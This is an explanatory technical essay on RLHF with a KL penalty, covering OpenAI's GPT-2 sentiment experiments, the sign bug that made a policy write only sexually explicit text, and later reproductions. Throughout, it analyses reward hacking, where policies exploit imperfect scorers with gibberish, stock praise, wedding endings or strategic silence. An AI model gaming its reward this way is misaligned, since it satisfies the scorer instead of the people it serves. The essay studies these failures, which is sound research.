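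Ziegler and colleagues also trained several policies with the penalty, starting from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and plotted each one's average score against its KL divergence from the reference model. Policies that had moved further from that model scored higher. The plot also shows their estimate of the best possible score at each divergence.

The curve of best scores rises steeply at first and then flattens. Its slope at any point is the β for which that point is optimal. At β = 1, the best policy lies where another nat of divergence would add one point to the score. In the three-text example, the first 2.3 nats added 3.6 points to the average score, and the next 67 nats added 4 points.

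The trained policies scored below this curve. Longer training closed most of the gap, so most of the shortfall came from stopping PPO too early rather than from PPO getting stuck on a bad solution. Part of an unfinished policy's divergence comes from changes that barely raise the score, so two policies with the same divergence of 8 nats can have considerably different scores.

As a rule of thumb, estimating the optimum at a divergence of K nats takes about e^K samples from the reference model for each prompt, or about 150 samples at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10 and 485 million at 20. A policy that writes gibberish probably has a much larger divergence. If the reference model gave each of 12 tokens a probability of one in 10,000, a policy that always wrote that string would have a divergence of about 110 nats. No one can draw e¹¹⁰ samples, so the comparison with the optimum covers only policies that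 still write more or less ordinary text.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, samples become less natural as scores rise. They base this on reading the text, since the plot contains no measure of naturalness. Some later readers have treated the plot as a measure of quality. In the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Zhang labels the average reward "quality" and the KL divergence "loss of diversity". Neither label fits the mock sentiment task, because the policies with an average score of +8.0 wrote the worst text in the paper, and the one with the entropy bonus wrote highly varied text far from anything the reference model would write.

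### Five thousand human choices

Ziegler and colleagues next replaced the classifier with a reward model trained on real people's choices. Labelers hired through the company Scale AI picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, and the reward model r learned to predict their choices with a four-way version of the preference formula:

$$P(\text{choose } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

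If one continuation scores 1 and the other three score 0, for example, the reward model predicts a 48% chance that a labeler will choose the first. Training raises the predicted probability of the continuation the labeler chose. A single pass through the 5,000 comparisons, in batches of eight, took 625 updates.

The policy then trained on the reward model, with a target divergence of 10 nats. The program cut each continuation at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, because labelers find it easier to compare whole sentences. A continuation without a full stop in that range received a fixed score of −1, which is one standard deviation below the reference model's average on the reward model's scale.

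Ziegler and colleagues compared policies two at a time, generating two continuations from each policy for each of 1,024 passages kept out of training. Three labelers judged each set of four continuations, and the majority decided which policy won. The policy trained on 5,000 comparisons beat GPT-2 without reinforcement learning on 88% of passages, according to the paper's results table (the introduction has 86%). It also beat the policy trained on the mock sentiment classifier on 77% of passages.

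More human data made hardly any difference. The policy trained on 5,000 comparisons won 48% of the time against one trained on 20,000, and 50% of the time against one whose reward model had received fresh comparisons during training. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style tasks may need so few labels because language models already learn to recognise sentiment from ordinary text.

The results table does not compare the mock sentiment policy with GPT-2 directly, but a rough estimate can be made from how each did against the policy trained on labelers' choices. That policy beat GPT-2 88% of the time (odds of 7.3 to 1) and the mock sentiment policy 77% of the time (odds of 3.3 to 1). If preferences between policies follow the same logistic formula as preferences between texts, the mock sentiment policy would beat GPT-2 in about 69% of contexts. Training on product reviews probably made the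 text happier in the labelers' eyes, but much less than training on their own choices did.

The 77% has a sampling error of only about 2.6 percentage points either way for 1,024 contexts, but this leaves out the variation between training runs, which Ziegler and colleagues considered the largest source of uncertainty and had no estimate of. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) also acknowledges that the judges were the same labelers whose choices had trained the winning policy. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it can reward a policy for learning the labelers' quirks.

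The reward model and the classifier also differed in more than their training data. The reward model started from a 774-million-parameter language model, while the classifier had only six small layers, so a large classifier trained on the same Amazon reviews might have done better. Ziegler and colleagues also do not state how far the mock sentiment policy diverged from the reference model in this comparison, and it may have been more or less than 10 nats. The 77% is good evidence that this classifier was a poor substitute for these labelers, but weaker evidence that training on reviews was the cause.

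### Positive reviews and happy characters

The printed samples give some idea of what the labelers were choosing between. Ziegler and colleagues show three random continuations from each policy for each of three passages. Here is one from each set:

| Passage | Policy trained on the mock sentiment classifier | Policy trained on human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn mentions a story about a man called Paul Gibson | "I love that story. You should read it again." | "He was a good man, with a great smile" |
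| Three people approach a constable at a police station | "He was kidnapped by these guys," the boy said | "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them" |
| Vikings push a woman to the floor in front of Gunnar | "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." | "his pretty, blue eyes were filled with contentment" |

Nearly all of this is grammatical, and most of it fits the passage. The penalty evidently kept the text readable under both scorers, but the two policies' continuations are positive in different ways. Four of the nine from the mock sentiment policy contain something like a customer's verdict: a story is great, a story deserves a second reading, a room is lovable, or someone "will not regret this". The policy trained on human comparisons mostly describes pleasant people. Some form of the word "smile" appears in seven of its nine continuations, compared with two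 from the mock sentiment policy and none from GPT-2 before reinforcement learning.

The labelers' instructions explain much of this. Labelers were to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood implied by the events. An Amazon review usually has no characters, only a customer with an opinion about a product. A glowing review of a war novel can describe one atrocity after another. In the full continuation about Paul Gibson, he "just sat around and watched", and then the speaker declares love for the story, which makes it a favourable review but a mediocre happy scene.

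The instructions also told labelers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even when its attitude was positive. Amazon customers had no such rule and gave stars based on their satisfaction with a purchase, so the product-review classifier could learn about offensive language only through its association with good or bad ratings.

Nine continuations from three passages are too few to measure any of these tendencies. The mock sentiment policy also did what the labelers wanted in one continuation, where the constable looks up "with a friendly smile". Its kidnapping line is hardly positive, which suggests that the penalty allowed plenty of ordinary prose.

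The labelers' choices did not settle what counts as positive sentiment. When two of the paper's authors judged the same four continuations, they picked the same one 62% of the time, but an author and a hired labeler agreed only 44% of the time. The reward model learned an average of the hired labelers' noisy preferences. The margin in the final comparison could have been different if the authors had judged it themselves.

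### Repeating the human-comparison runs

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's runs based on human comparisons. The engineers wrote their own training program and ran it alongside OpenAI's original. Part of OpenAI's data had been corrupted or lost, so they substituted a similar collection of books. The two programs' learning curves were nearly identical for both sentiment and descriptive writing. This is decent evidence that the method works as published, but the reproduction did not cover the mock sentiment classifier or the runs without a penalty.

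The settings that Hugging Face took from OpenAI's code have a target divergence of 6 nats for both tasks, but the paper gives 10 for sentiment. A sentiment policy trained with these settings should therefore stay closer to the reference model than the published one.

The engineers also found that a software detail could push a policy's divergence far past its target. Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, adds a small constant to a divisor to keep it from getting too close to zero. The programming libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow apply this constant differently, and PyTorch's version makes larger changes early in training. In one test, PyTorch's version had raised one token's probability by a factor of 1.8 after the first two passes of training, while the largest increase with OpenAI's original was a factor of 1.2. One sentiment run with the largest GPT-2 reached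 a divergence of 17.5, almost three times the target, which the engineers took as a sign of overoptimization. The controller changes β too slowly to prevent such a jump.

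## The sign error that made GPT-2 write sexually explicit text

A different software error ruined one of OpenAI's runs in 2019. While restructuring their training code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations it should have discouraged. They were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. By then the policy wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocuous.

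The KL penalty kept this policy's text fluent, unlike the text from policies trained without one. The reversed score determined what the text was about.

The only published accounts are one paragraph in the paper and a nearly identical one in OpenAI's blog post. OpenAI released no samples, scores, divergence measurements or model size for the run, so the claim that the policy wrote only explicit text rests on the researchers' own reading of its output. They had little reason to exaggerate their own mistake, but nobody else can check how many continuations they read or how quickly the output changed.

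### Why explicit text had the lowest scores

The labelers' rule against explicit and offensive text applied even to positive continuations, so they had to choose a dull continuation over a cheerful, sexually explicit one.

The labelers only picked the best of four continuations, but the reward model still learned to give explicit text very low scores. If all four have equal scores, the reward model predicts that each has a 25% chance of being chosen. When labelers keep passing over the explicit one, training lowers its score relative to the others. Once its score is 4 points below the other three, its predicted chance is 0.6%. A gloomy continuation is also often passed over, but it is sometimes chosen over three gloomier ones, and each time training raises its score again. An explicit continuation should be chosen only when all four are explicit.

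Ziegler and colleagues write that their instructions told people to give sexually explicit text "very low ratings", although the published procedure has no ratings. The faulty run may date from the earlier version of the project, in which labelers rated texts from 1 to 10, or the phrase may be imprecise. Either way, explicit text would end up at the bottom of the scale.

### Four combinations of signs

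The reward has two parts, the score and the KL penalty, and a bug can reverse either of them:

$$R(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) - b\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

In a correct program, a and b are both +1. A reversed score means a = −1, and a reversed penalty means b = −1.

To see what each combination does, we can add a fourth text to the earlier made-up example. It is explicit but fluent, with a probability of 0.001 under the reference model and a score of −4. The neutral text's probability falls to 0.899 to make room for it. The positive text still has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 4, and gibberish a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a score of 8. With β = 0.3, the best policies are:

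| Score | Penalty | What training favours | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | High scores, close to the reference model | Positive text, over 99.99% |
| Reversed | Correct | Low scores, close to the reference model | Explicit text, 99.9% |
| Correct | Reversed | High scores, far from the reference model | Gibberish, 100% |
| Reversed | Reversed | Low scores, far from the reference model | Gibberish, 100% |

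If the error reverses only the sign of the score, the formula for the best policy still holds with −r in place of r. The explicit text then has a weight of 0.001 × e^(4/0.3), or about 617, while the neutral text has a weight of 0.9 and the other two have weights close to zero.

If the penalty is reversed, every nat of divergence adds 0.3 points instead of subtracting them. A policy that always writes gibberish has a divergence of 69.1 nats, which adds 20.7 points. The correct score adds another 8, for a total of 28.7, and the positive text comes second with 4.7. The reversed score subtracts 8 instead, which leaves gibberish with 12.7, still ahead of the explicit text with 6.1. Mixing several texts doesn't help, because the penalty includes an entropy bonus, and reversing it penalizes variety.

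The imbalance is much worse with real language. A string of 24 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million under the reference model, would get about 99 points just for being improbable. OpenAI's reward model could hardly outweigh that, because its scores for ordinary text had a standard deviation of 1.

Training might not find the best policy. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every log ratio is zero at first and the earliest updates follow the score alone. With a reversed penalty, any text that has become more likely then earns extra reward, and the next update makes it more likely still. In the four-text example with both signs reversed, training would probably get stuck repeating the explicit text, since it would never sample the gibberish. A real policy, though, can drift toward gibberish one token at a time, and a reversed penalty would reward it for each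 improbable token.

The controller that adjusts β normally raises it when the divergence is above the target, which pulls the policy back. With a reversed penalty, a higher β rewards the policy more for diverging, so the divergence grows and β rises again. At the maximum rate of 2% per batch, β would grow about a thousandfold every 350 batches, and a full run had about 1,950 batches. OpenAI has not said whether the faulty run used the controller, but if it did, a reversed penalty would be very hard to reconcile with readable text at the end.

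Only the second row, then, fits the incident. It also helps explain why the policy wrote explicit text instead of merely sad text, which is far more common in novels. Suppose a sad continuation has a probability of 0.1 and a score of −2. With the score reversed and β = 0.3, its weight is about 79, so the policy would write the explicit text about eight times as often as the sad text. At β = 1, the sad text would be about 14 times as common as the explicit text. The policy favors explicit text only if the text's score is low enough, and the penalty weak enough, to make up for its rarity. The labelers' rule probably made the score low enough.

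The policy would also have been likely to sample some explicit text by chance. If each continuation had a 0.001 probability of being explicit, a batch of 1,024 would contain about one, and with the score reversed, that continuation would be strongly reinforced. The same would happen after almost any passage, because labelers had to reject explicit text whatever came before it.

### How one bug could reverse two signs

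The paper's explanation of the bug is puzzling. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a reversed reward normally leads to incoherent output, but this bug also reversed the penalty, so the policy kept to natural language. Taken literally, reversing both the score and the penalty gives the last row of the table, where the result is gibberish. The claim about a reversed reward is odd too, because reversing only the score gives the second row, where the text is coherent.

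Both statements make sense if "the reward" means the combined reward R, with the penalty already in it. Negating R reverses the score and the penalty together, which produces incoherent text, just as the paper has it. If the bug also reversed the penalty's sign inside R, the penalty is negated twice and comes out correct:

$$-\left[r(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right] = -r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

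This reading, shown in the second row, is an inference that OpenAI has not confirmed. The researchers may instead have been loosely describing a simpler bug. Whatever the code looked like, fluent text with very low scores implies that the score was effectively reversed and the penalty was not.

Restructuring could cause such a bug because programmers can put the minus sign in more than one place. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used library for this kind of training, describes the penalty as a positive number that the program subtracts from the score. A program can also make the penalty negative and add it. Someone who switches between these conventions but changes only the penalty's sign, or only the subtraction, reverses the penalty. Training software also usually minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, which requires another minus sign in front of the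 whole expression. A programmer who rearranged all of this at once could plausibly get both signs wrong.

OpenAI's released code is presumably the version after the fix, since Hugging Face's engineers ran it and saw sentiment scores improve normally. It therefore shows how the penalty was supposed to work, but not what the faulty version looked like. According to the description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*, the release also has no code for generating labels, and OpenAI tested it only with the smallest GPT-2.

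### What later accounts added

Most people who know the story probably know it from Rational Animations' video *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (2024). Jai wrote the script, and a forum user called Writer reworked it and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. They explain the double reversal the same way as above, with a "Coherence Coach" standing for the penalty and a "Megacoach" for the combined reward. The inverted code affects both. They acknowledge that OpenAI never revealed the details and call a single deleted minus sign plausible, so the video offers a sensible guess about the mechanism but no independent evidence for it.

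Other details in the video go beyond the record:

- The video's description has OpenAI trying to make GPT-2 "as helpful and ethical as possible". The actual task was to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way.
- In the script, one researcher makes a typo just before going home for the night. OpenAI mentions only a code refactor and gives neither a person nor a time.
- The script's example of gibberish, which includes the words "doggo apple helping pie", is invented. The real gibberish was the string containing "These These These", and it came from a different experiment.
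- The script describes a feedback loop in which labelers keep rejecting explicit text during the run, the reward model learns from their choices, and the reversed reward pushes the policy further. OpenAI never described such a loop.

The feedback loop is possible. In runs with online data collection, labelers judged the policy's latest writing and the reward model learned from their choices. If they picked the least explicit of four explicit continuations, the reward model would learn to give more explicit text lower scores, and the reversed reward would favour the most explicit. But the incident could have happened without this loop, because a reward model trained once, before the run, would already give explicit text low scores.

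An older discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, accepts OpenAI's account without question. Its participants debate whether a similar bug in a far more capable system could cause an outcome worse than human extinction, but none of them asks how the text could stay fluent with two signs reversed. One commenter says OpenAI turned the system off, but Ziegler and colleagues noticed the problem only after training had finished.

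One commenter there had made sign errors many times and reported that the system usually just failed to learn. They estimated a chance of less than one in a million that such an error would make a system trained from scratch kill everyone before anyone noticed. But GPT-2 was not trained from scratch. It could write fluent English before it received any reward, so a reversed score only had to change what it wrote about. The commenter allowed that a reversed goal would be a more realistic worry in a system that already had a great deal of knowledge, but doubted that anyone would build one by inserting a goal afterwards. GPT-2 falls somewhere between the two cases, because it learned language before it received any reward, but learned what to do with the reward only gradually.

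### Letting labelers stop a run

Ziegler and colleagues suggested a remedy based on Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull an "Andon cord" to report a fault and stop the line. A similar mechanism would let any labeler stop a training run that had gone wrong, even while the researchers slept.

This would work only if labelers see what the policy is writing. They do with online data collection, and OpenAI typically received a label about 30 minutes after generating the text. Labelers would also need a way to tell a fault from bad luck, since their instructions prepared them for occasional explicit text. In the four-text example, the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing four explicit continuations, so a labeler who saw a few such sets in a row could be certain that something was wrong.

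The proposed cord fits badly with the way the team planned to collect labels. With offline data collection, which worked just as well for the sentiment task, the labelers finish before the policy starts training, so nobody is left to pull the cord. For future projects, the team preferred to collect labels in batches, with a complete round of policy training between batches. A run with the sign error would then also finish before any labeler saw its output, although the labelers could still prevent another round.

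An automatic alarm could miss this kind of bug. In the example, a correct program ends with an average score of 4.0. The program with the reversed score ends with an average of −4.0, but this appears as +4.0 if the program records the score after reversing it. The divergence would be 6.9 nats, below the target of 10 that OpenAI used for sentiment. Someone who looked only at the charts would see a successful run. OpenAI has not published its own charts, which may have given a clearer warning.

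Simple tests before a long run would be a more dependable safeguard than reading the code, although another hour of reading might have prevented this incident, as one participant in the forum discussion thought. A programmer can catch a reversed score by checking that a cheerful continuation gets a higher reward than an explicit one, and a reversed penalty by checking that the reward for a text falls when the policy's probability for it rises.

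### Sign errors in later documentation

The second check matters because a reversed penalty is hard to spot at the start of training, when the divergence is still small. For example, the formula printed in Hugging Face's explanation of OpenAI's code adds β times the log ratio to the score, whereas the paper subtracts it. For a three-token response with a score of 0.4 and log ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 (a total of 0.26), the correct reward is 0.36 and the printed formula gives 0.44 when β is 0.15, its starting value for the sentiment task. The error is almost certainly only in the explanation, because Hugging Face's own program reproduced OpenAI's learning curves.

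PyTorch's documentation for *KLPENPPOLoss*, a variant of PPO, has a similar problem. This variant limits the divergence between the policy before and after an update, rather than its divergence from a reference model. The printed formula subtracts β times the divergence from the loss. Training minimizes the loss, so this formula would reward large changes to the policy. The sign is probably wrong, because the accompanying text describes a β that keeps the divergence near a target and prevents the two policies from moving too far apart. The code may not have the same mistake.

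Reward code can also be wrong when every sign is correct. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined a study in which language models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. The reward model received the question, two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it had no sound basis for rewarding correct answers, though a persuasive argument could still earn a high score. The program also cut the policy's copies of the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

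## Readable text that repeats the same phrases or subjects

A policy trained on a sentiment classifier often writes correct sentences but repeats the same few phrases after every prompt, or brings every story to the same subject. This is easier to miss than the gibberish such training can also produce, because each text looks acceptable on its own and the repetition shows only when someone reads many of them.

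In the best-documented cases, several groups trained GPT-2 to write positive continuations of film reviews from the IMDB dataset. The results depend heavily on whether they kept the KL penalty.

### Film reviews with the penalty in place

Hugging Face's TRL tutorial, a common starting point, uses a GPT-2 already fine-tuned for one epoch on the IMDB reviews, so the reference model writes film reviews by default. The tutorial keeps the KL penalty, with β starting at 0.2 and a target divergence of 6 nats. It warns that the run probably ends before the divergence settles at the target, and recommends a longer run or a higher starting β. A higher β would help only if the divergence was too large, so the policy had probably moved more than 6 nats from the reference model.

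Its text stayed readable all the same. The page for one model trained this way, von Werra's *lvwerra/gpt2-imdb-pos*, lists three prompts with the continuations before and after training on 25,600 samples:

| Prompt | Before (paraphrased) | After | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd never seen a" | A remark about Victorian architecture | "film of this caliber, and I think it's wonder..." | 3.30 | 4.16 |
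| "I love John's work" | A complaint about having to write something | "and I hereby recommend this film. I am really..." | −1.90 | 4.16 |
| "I's a big struggle" | A remark about how someone behaves, then a byline | ", but overall I'm happy with the changes even ..." | −1.60 | 2.65 |

All three new continuations fit their prompts, though "I hereby recommend this film" could follow almost anything. The top two scores differ by less than 0.001, so the classifier's raw score probably levels off near 4.16, even though the formula sets no upper limit.

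### Weakening the penalty

Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, varied the penalty systematically, using their own training library, RL4LMs. One of their test tasks was continuing film reviews. The prompt was up to 64 tokens of a real review, GPT-2 added 48 tokens, and a classifier trained on the IMDB labels scored the text's sentiment from 0 to 1. Unlike the tutorial, they started from ordinary GPT-2, with no extra training on reviews.

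They set a target divergence and let the program adjust β, as OpenAI had done. Their formula measures the divergence per token, so a target of 0.1 allows about 4.8 nats over 48 tokens, a little less than OpenAI's targets. An infinite target means that no divergence is ever too large, which in effect removes the penalty. The figures are averages over five random seeds:

| Target per token | Sentiment | Perplexity | Share of word pairs that are distinct | Word pairs that occur only once |
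|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 | 47,620 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 | 48,380 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 | 46,336 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 | 45,158 |
| Infinite | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 | 31,181 |

Sifa and colleagues measure naturalness by perplexity, which expresses a language model's uncertainty about each token as a number of equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The three finite targets changed the text only slightly. Without the penalty, sentiment rose far more, but the variety of word pairs fell by a third. Sifa and colleagues report that the policy produced positive phrases such as "worth watching" and "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the context.

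Their printed samples give a better idea of the text than the averages do. One prompt is a thoughtful review of *Shame*, Ingmar Bergman's bleak film about war. The policy trained without the penalty finishes the sentence sensibly, then writes "I highly recommend these movies!" three times, in between ratings of 4 out of 5 and 5 out of 5. Another prompt describes a missing wife whose sister is searching for her. The continuation mentions the police and then switches to a Christmas film, described as "a wonderful family movie with a wonderful soundtrack and wonderful characters".

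Both continuations start out relevant to the prompt and turn to praise later. One reason may be that Sifa and colleagues discounted the reward by 5% for each step back from the end, so the first of 48 tokens got only about 9% as much credit as the last. (Their list of settings gives a discount of 1%, which would make that figure 62%.) The first few words also have to complete the prompt's unfinished sentence, and GPT-2 was already good at that.

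Perplexity alone would not have revealed the repetition, because text can become less natural without becoming more repetitive. When Sifa and colleagues trained with PPO and no discounting, perplexity rose to 41.0, almost as high as without the penalty, but the share of distinct word pairs stayed at 0.295.

Three people rated each of 100 texts per method for coherence and sentiment. Unmodified GPT-2 averaged 3.60 for coherence, PPO with the penalty 3.46 and PPO without it 3.16, while the real reviews averaged 4.13. Average sentiment ratings for the three versions of GPT-2 rose in the same order, from 3.10 to 3.58 to 4.36. The raters agreed only slightly more than chance, although the differences between PPO with and without the penalty were statistically significant. They judged each continuation on its own, so a phrase that appeared after every prompt would lower the ratings no more than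 one that appeared once. The coherence ratings therefore probably understate how repetitive the policy's text had become.

### A scorer built on a word list

Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, repeated the Hugging Face experiment and changed one part at a time. When they removed the KL penalty, the reward rose faster and ended higher. In other runs, they replaced the neural classifier with VADER, a program that rates sentiment with fixed rules. GPT-2 and Pythia 410M, another small language model, improved steadily under both scorers. Llama Code, a 13-billion-parameter model, hardly improved under either, and Padula and Soemers suspected that a software incompatibility was the cause.

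VADER looks up each word in a list of words that people have rated for sentiment. It adjusts the ratings for things like negation and emphasis, adds them up to a total t, and converts the total to a score between −1 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+15}}$$

If a word has a rating of +3, a text that contains it once scores 0.61. Using it twice brings the score to 0.84, four times to 0.95 and eight times to 0.99. A string of positive words with no grammar can therefore score near the maximum, but most of the gain comes from the first few words.

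Padula and Soemers published reward curves for their GPT-2 sentiment runs but no samples, so readers can't tell whether the text was natural, repetitive or meaningless. They acknowledge that the policy trained without the penalty may have raised its sentiment score at the expense of style or grammar.

In another of their experiments, the policy did end up giving the same answer to every prompt. They trained a small network from scratch, with no KL penalty, to simplify sums of five random digits. The reward for missing the correct total by d was 2/(1 + e^(d/10)), so an exact answer earned 1 and a miss of 5 earned 0.76. Without a bonus for variety, the policy learned to always answer 23. The average total is 22.5, and 23 is typically wrong by about 5, so the policy earned about three quarters of the maximum reward without adding the digits.

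The number 23 is the wrong answer to most sums, and the scorer always gave the correct answer a higher reward, but the policy still settled on 23 because it had not learned to use the prompt. Identical output after different prompts, such as OpenAI's gibberish after all three printed prompts, therefore does not prove that the scorer ignores the prompt. The comparison is limited, because GPT-2 can use its prompts far better than this untrained network could.

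### Why phrases instead of gibberish

OpenAI's policy and the RL4LMs policy both started from GPT-2 and trained on a sentiment score without a penalty. One wrote "These These These" and the other wrote recommendations. Their settings differed in several ways, and the Hugging Face tutorial differed from both:

| | OpenAI, 2019 | RL4LMs | TRL tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training before the reward | Books | None | Film reviews |
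| Prompts | Passages from books | Film reviews | Openings of film reviews |
| Scorer's training data | Product reviews | Film reviews | Film reviews |
| Reward | Log odds | Score from 0 to 1 | Raw number for "positive" |
| KL penalty | None | None | Yes |
| Continuations | 2 million in a full run | About 1,300 | About 20,000 |
| Result | Gibberish | Stock phrases | Readable praise |

A bounded reward is one possible explanation. The RL4LMs score is presumably the classifier's probability, which levels off near 1, whereas log odds can keep rising. Suppose training can either turn an unfavourable continuation (rated 20% positive) into a clearly favourable one (95%), or turn a clearly favourable one into gibberish rated 99.97%. If the reward is log odds, the first change adds 4.3 and the second adds 5.2, so training favours the gibberish. If the reward is probability, the first change adds 0.75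 and the second only about 0.05, so the incentive to improve the unfavourable text is about 15 times as large as the incentive to produce gibberish.

Saturation slows the drift to gibberish, but the text with the highest log odds also has the highest probability, so it still earns the highest reward when there is no penalty. Many PPO implementations also rescale the differences between rewards in each batch, which would magnify small differences once every text scored well. The RL4LMs policy had not reached that stage. Its average score was 0.838, so a good number of its continuations were still some way below the maximum, and it could gain more by adding a stock phrase to those than by distorting those that already scored well.

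Training length is at least as plausible an explanation. Sifa and colleagues trained for 64,000 steps, apparently one token each, or about 1,300 continuations of 48 tokens. OpenAI's full runs used about 1,500 times as many continuations. Because RL4LMs reused its samples, its listed settings still imply about 5,000 parameter updates, compared with about 7,800 in a full OpenAI run. But its step size was a fourteenth of the one in the Hugging Face tutorial, and the policy had far fewer chances to sample unusual strings. OpenAI's policy may also have produced stock phrases before it produced gibberish. The gibberish from the run with the entropy bonus still contains "Love this ride", which reads like part of a product review.

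Repetition does not require prior training on reviews, because the RL4LMs policy wrote its stock phrases without any. Sifa and colleagues also ran a version that first learned from positive reviews and then trained without the penalty. It was slightly less positive (sentiment 0.796) and slightly less repetitive (distinct-pair share 0.233) than the version that started from ordinary GPT-2.

The prompts may have the same effect, though. After 64 tokens of a film review, GPT-2 could naturally write "I highly recommend this movie", which a classifier trained on film reviews scores highly. The policy can raise its score a lot with text that already has a reasonable probability. OpenAI's policy had to continue novels and score well with a classifier of product reviews. Customers' phrases are improbable in the middle of a scene, so fluent praise started with a smaller advantage in probability over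 nonsense.

RL4LMs also sampled each token from only the 50 most likely at that position, whereas the tutorial sampled from the whole vocabulary. Training cannot directly reward a token outside the top 50, because it never appears in a sample. In the middle of an ordinary sentence, the fragment "prisingly" would almost certainly be outside the top 50. Changes to the shared parameters can still move such a token into the top 50 over time, but in a short run this filter probably kept out much of the nonsense.

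None of these projects changed only one of these factors, so we can only guess how much each factor mattered. Short training, matching prompts and the token filter together seem enough to explain the RL4LMs result, and saturation probably contributed. Rerunning the experiment with log odds as the reward would show how much saturation matters. The tutorial's result needs no such explanation, since the tutorial kept the penalty and its reward had no built-in limit.

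Chance may matter as well. In a toy project published in October 2026, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong trained the small chatbot Qwen3.5-2B on the ratings from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers, using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with 30 random seeds for each of two wordings of the rating question. The results varied widely and included professions of bliss or love for the universe, hyphenated word salad, and claims to have written "a complete and well-structured draft" worth 10 out of 10. Unlike a frozen classifier, the scorer changed along with the policy, so the runs had more freedom to diverge. Even so, the variation makes it risky to draw conclusions from a single run, whether or not it ended in gibberish.

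### Stories that end at a wedding

A policy can also repeat a subject while varying the words. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper, told another researcher about a GPT model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too far on a positive-sentiment reward model. Whatever the prompt, the model's continuation eventually described a wedding party. The transition usually made sense in the story, but in at least one case the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

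The story is second-hand, and the published version is a loose retelling without samples, settings or a date. Christiano said his colleagues had tested the policy only on prompts from fiction. But the behaviour is specific and he was in a position to know, so it probably happened more or less as described.

The proposed explanation is that the scorer measured sentiment poorly and classified weddings as positive with much higher confidence than other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring ending for any story.

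A modest advantage in score can be enough to make a policy repeat one subject, as the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows. Suppose the reference model ends 0.1% of stories with a wedding, 10% with some other happy event and the rest neutrally, and these endings score 6, 4 and 0. At β = 1, the best policy writes a wedding 6% of the time. At β = 0.3, it does so 89% of the time, because the two-point advantage multiplies the odds of a wedding over another happy ending by e^(2/0.3), or about 790. Both kinds of happy ending are fluent and positive, but the policy mostly writes weddings because they score higher.

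The same reasoning also makes sense of the section break. The penalty applies to the total improbability, so one abrupt change can incur a smaller penalty than a long series of small ones. Steering a murder mystery towards a wedding takes many slightly improbable sentences, but after a single improbable section break the policy can write an ordinary story about a wedding.

### Silence within a fixed budget

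In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) measured the penalty for such a switch. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model for the teacher. After each reply from the student, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

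An ordinary KL penalty did not work well for them. Once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised β enough to prevent this, the policy learned nothing useful. They therefore designed a network whose total divergence could not exceed a set limit, and gradually raised that limit during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher stopped speaking and the student did too, so they exchanged blank lines until the conversation ended. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, the policy could not change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used most of the 10 nats to make silence more likely and partly succeeded.

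Silent exchanges can earn a higher total reward because the classifier scores each reply separately. For example, if a silent exchange takes 8 tokens, 32 of them fit into the conversation and earn half a point each, for a total of 16. If a friendly exchange takes 32 tokens, only eight fit, and even perfect sentiment earns at most 8 points. Rating an empty line as neutral is reasonable. The problem is mostly that the ratings are added up with no penalty for short replies, so this result is weaker evidence of what the classifier treats as positive than the weddings are.

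Repeated silence incurs a surprisingly small penalty for diverging from the reference model. Language models tend to continue patterns, so after a few blank lines the reference model gives more of them a high probability. Suppose it gives the first silence a probability of 1 in 400, the second 1 in 7 and each later one 95%. The first then adds 6.0 nats to the penalty, the second 1.9 and the remaining 30 only about 1.5 together. The total for the conversation is about 9.5 nats, whereas it would be 192 if each of the 32 silences added as much as the first. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern in their runs, where the first few replies accounted for a large share of the total penalty.

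The same reasoning applies to "I highly recommend these movies!" The second and third repetitions are much more predictable than the first. A KL penalty therefore discourages a policy from starting to repeat itself more than from continuing.

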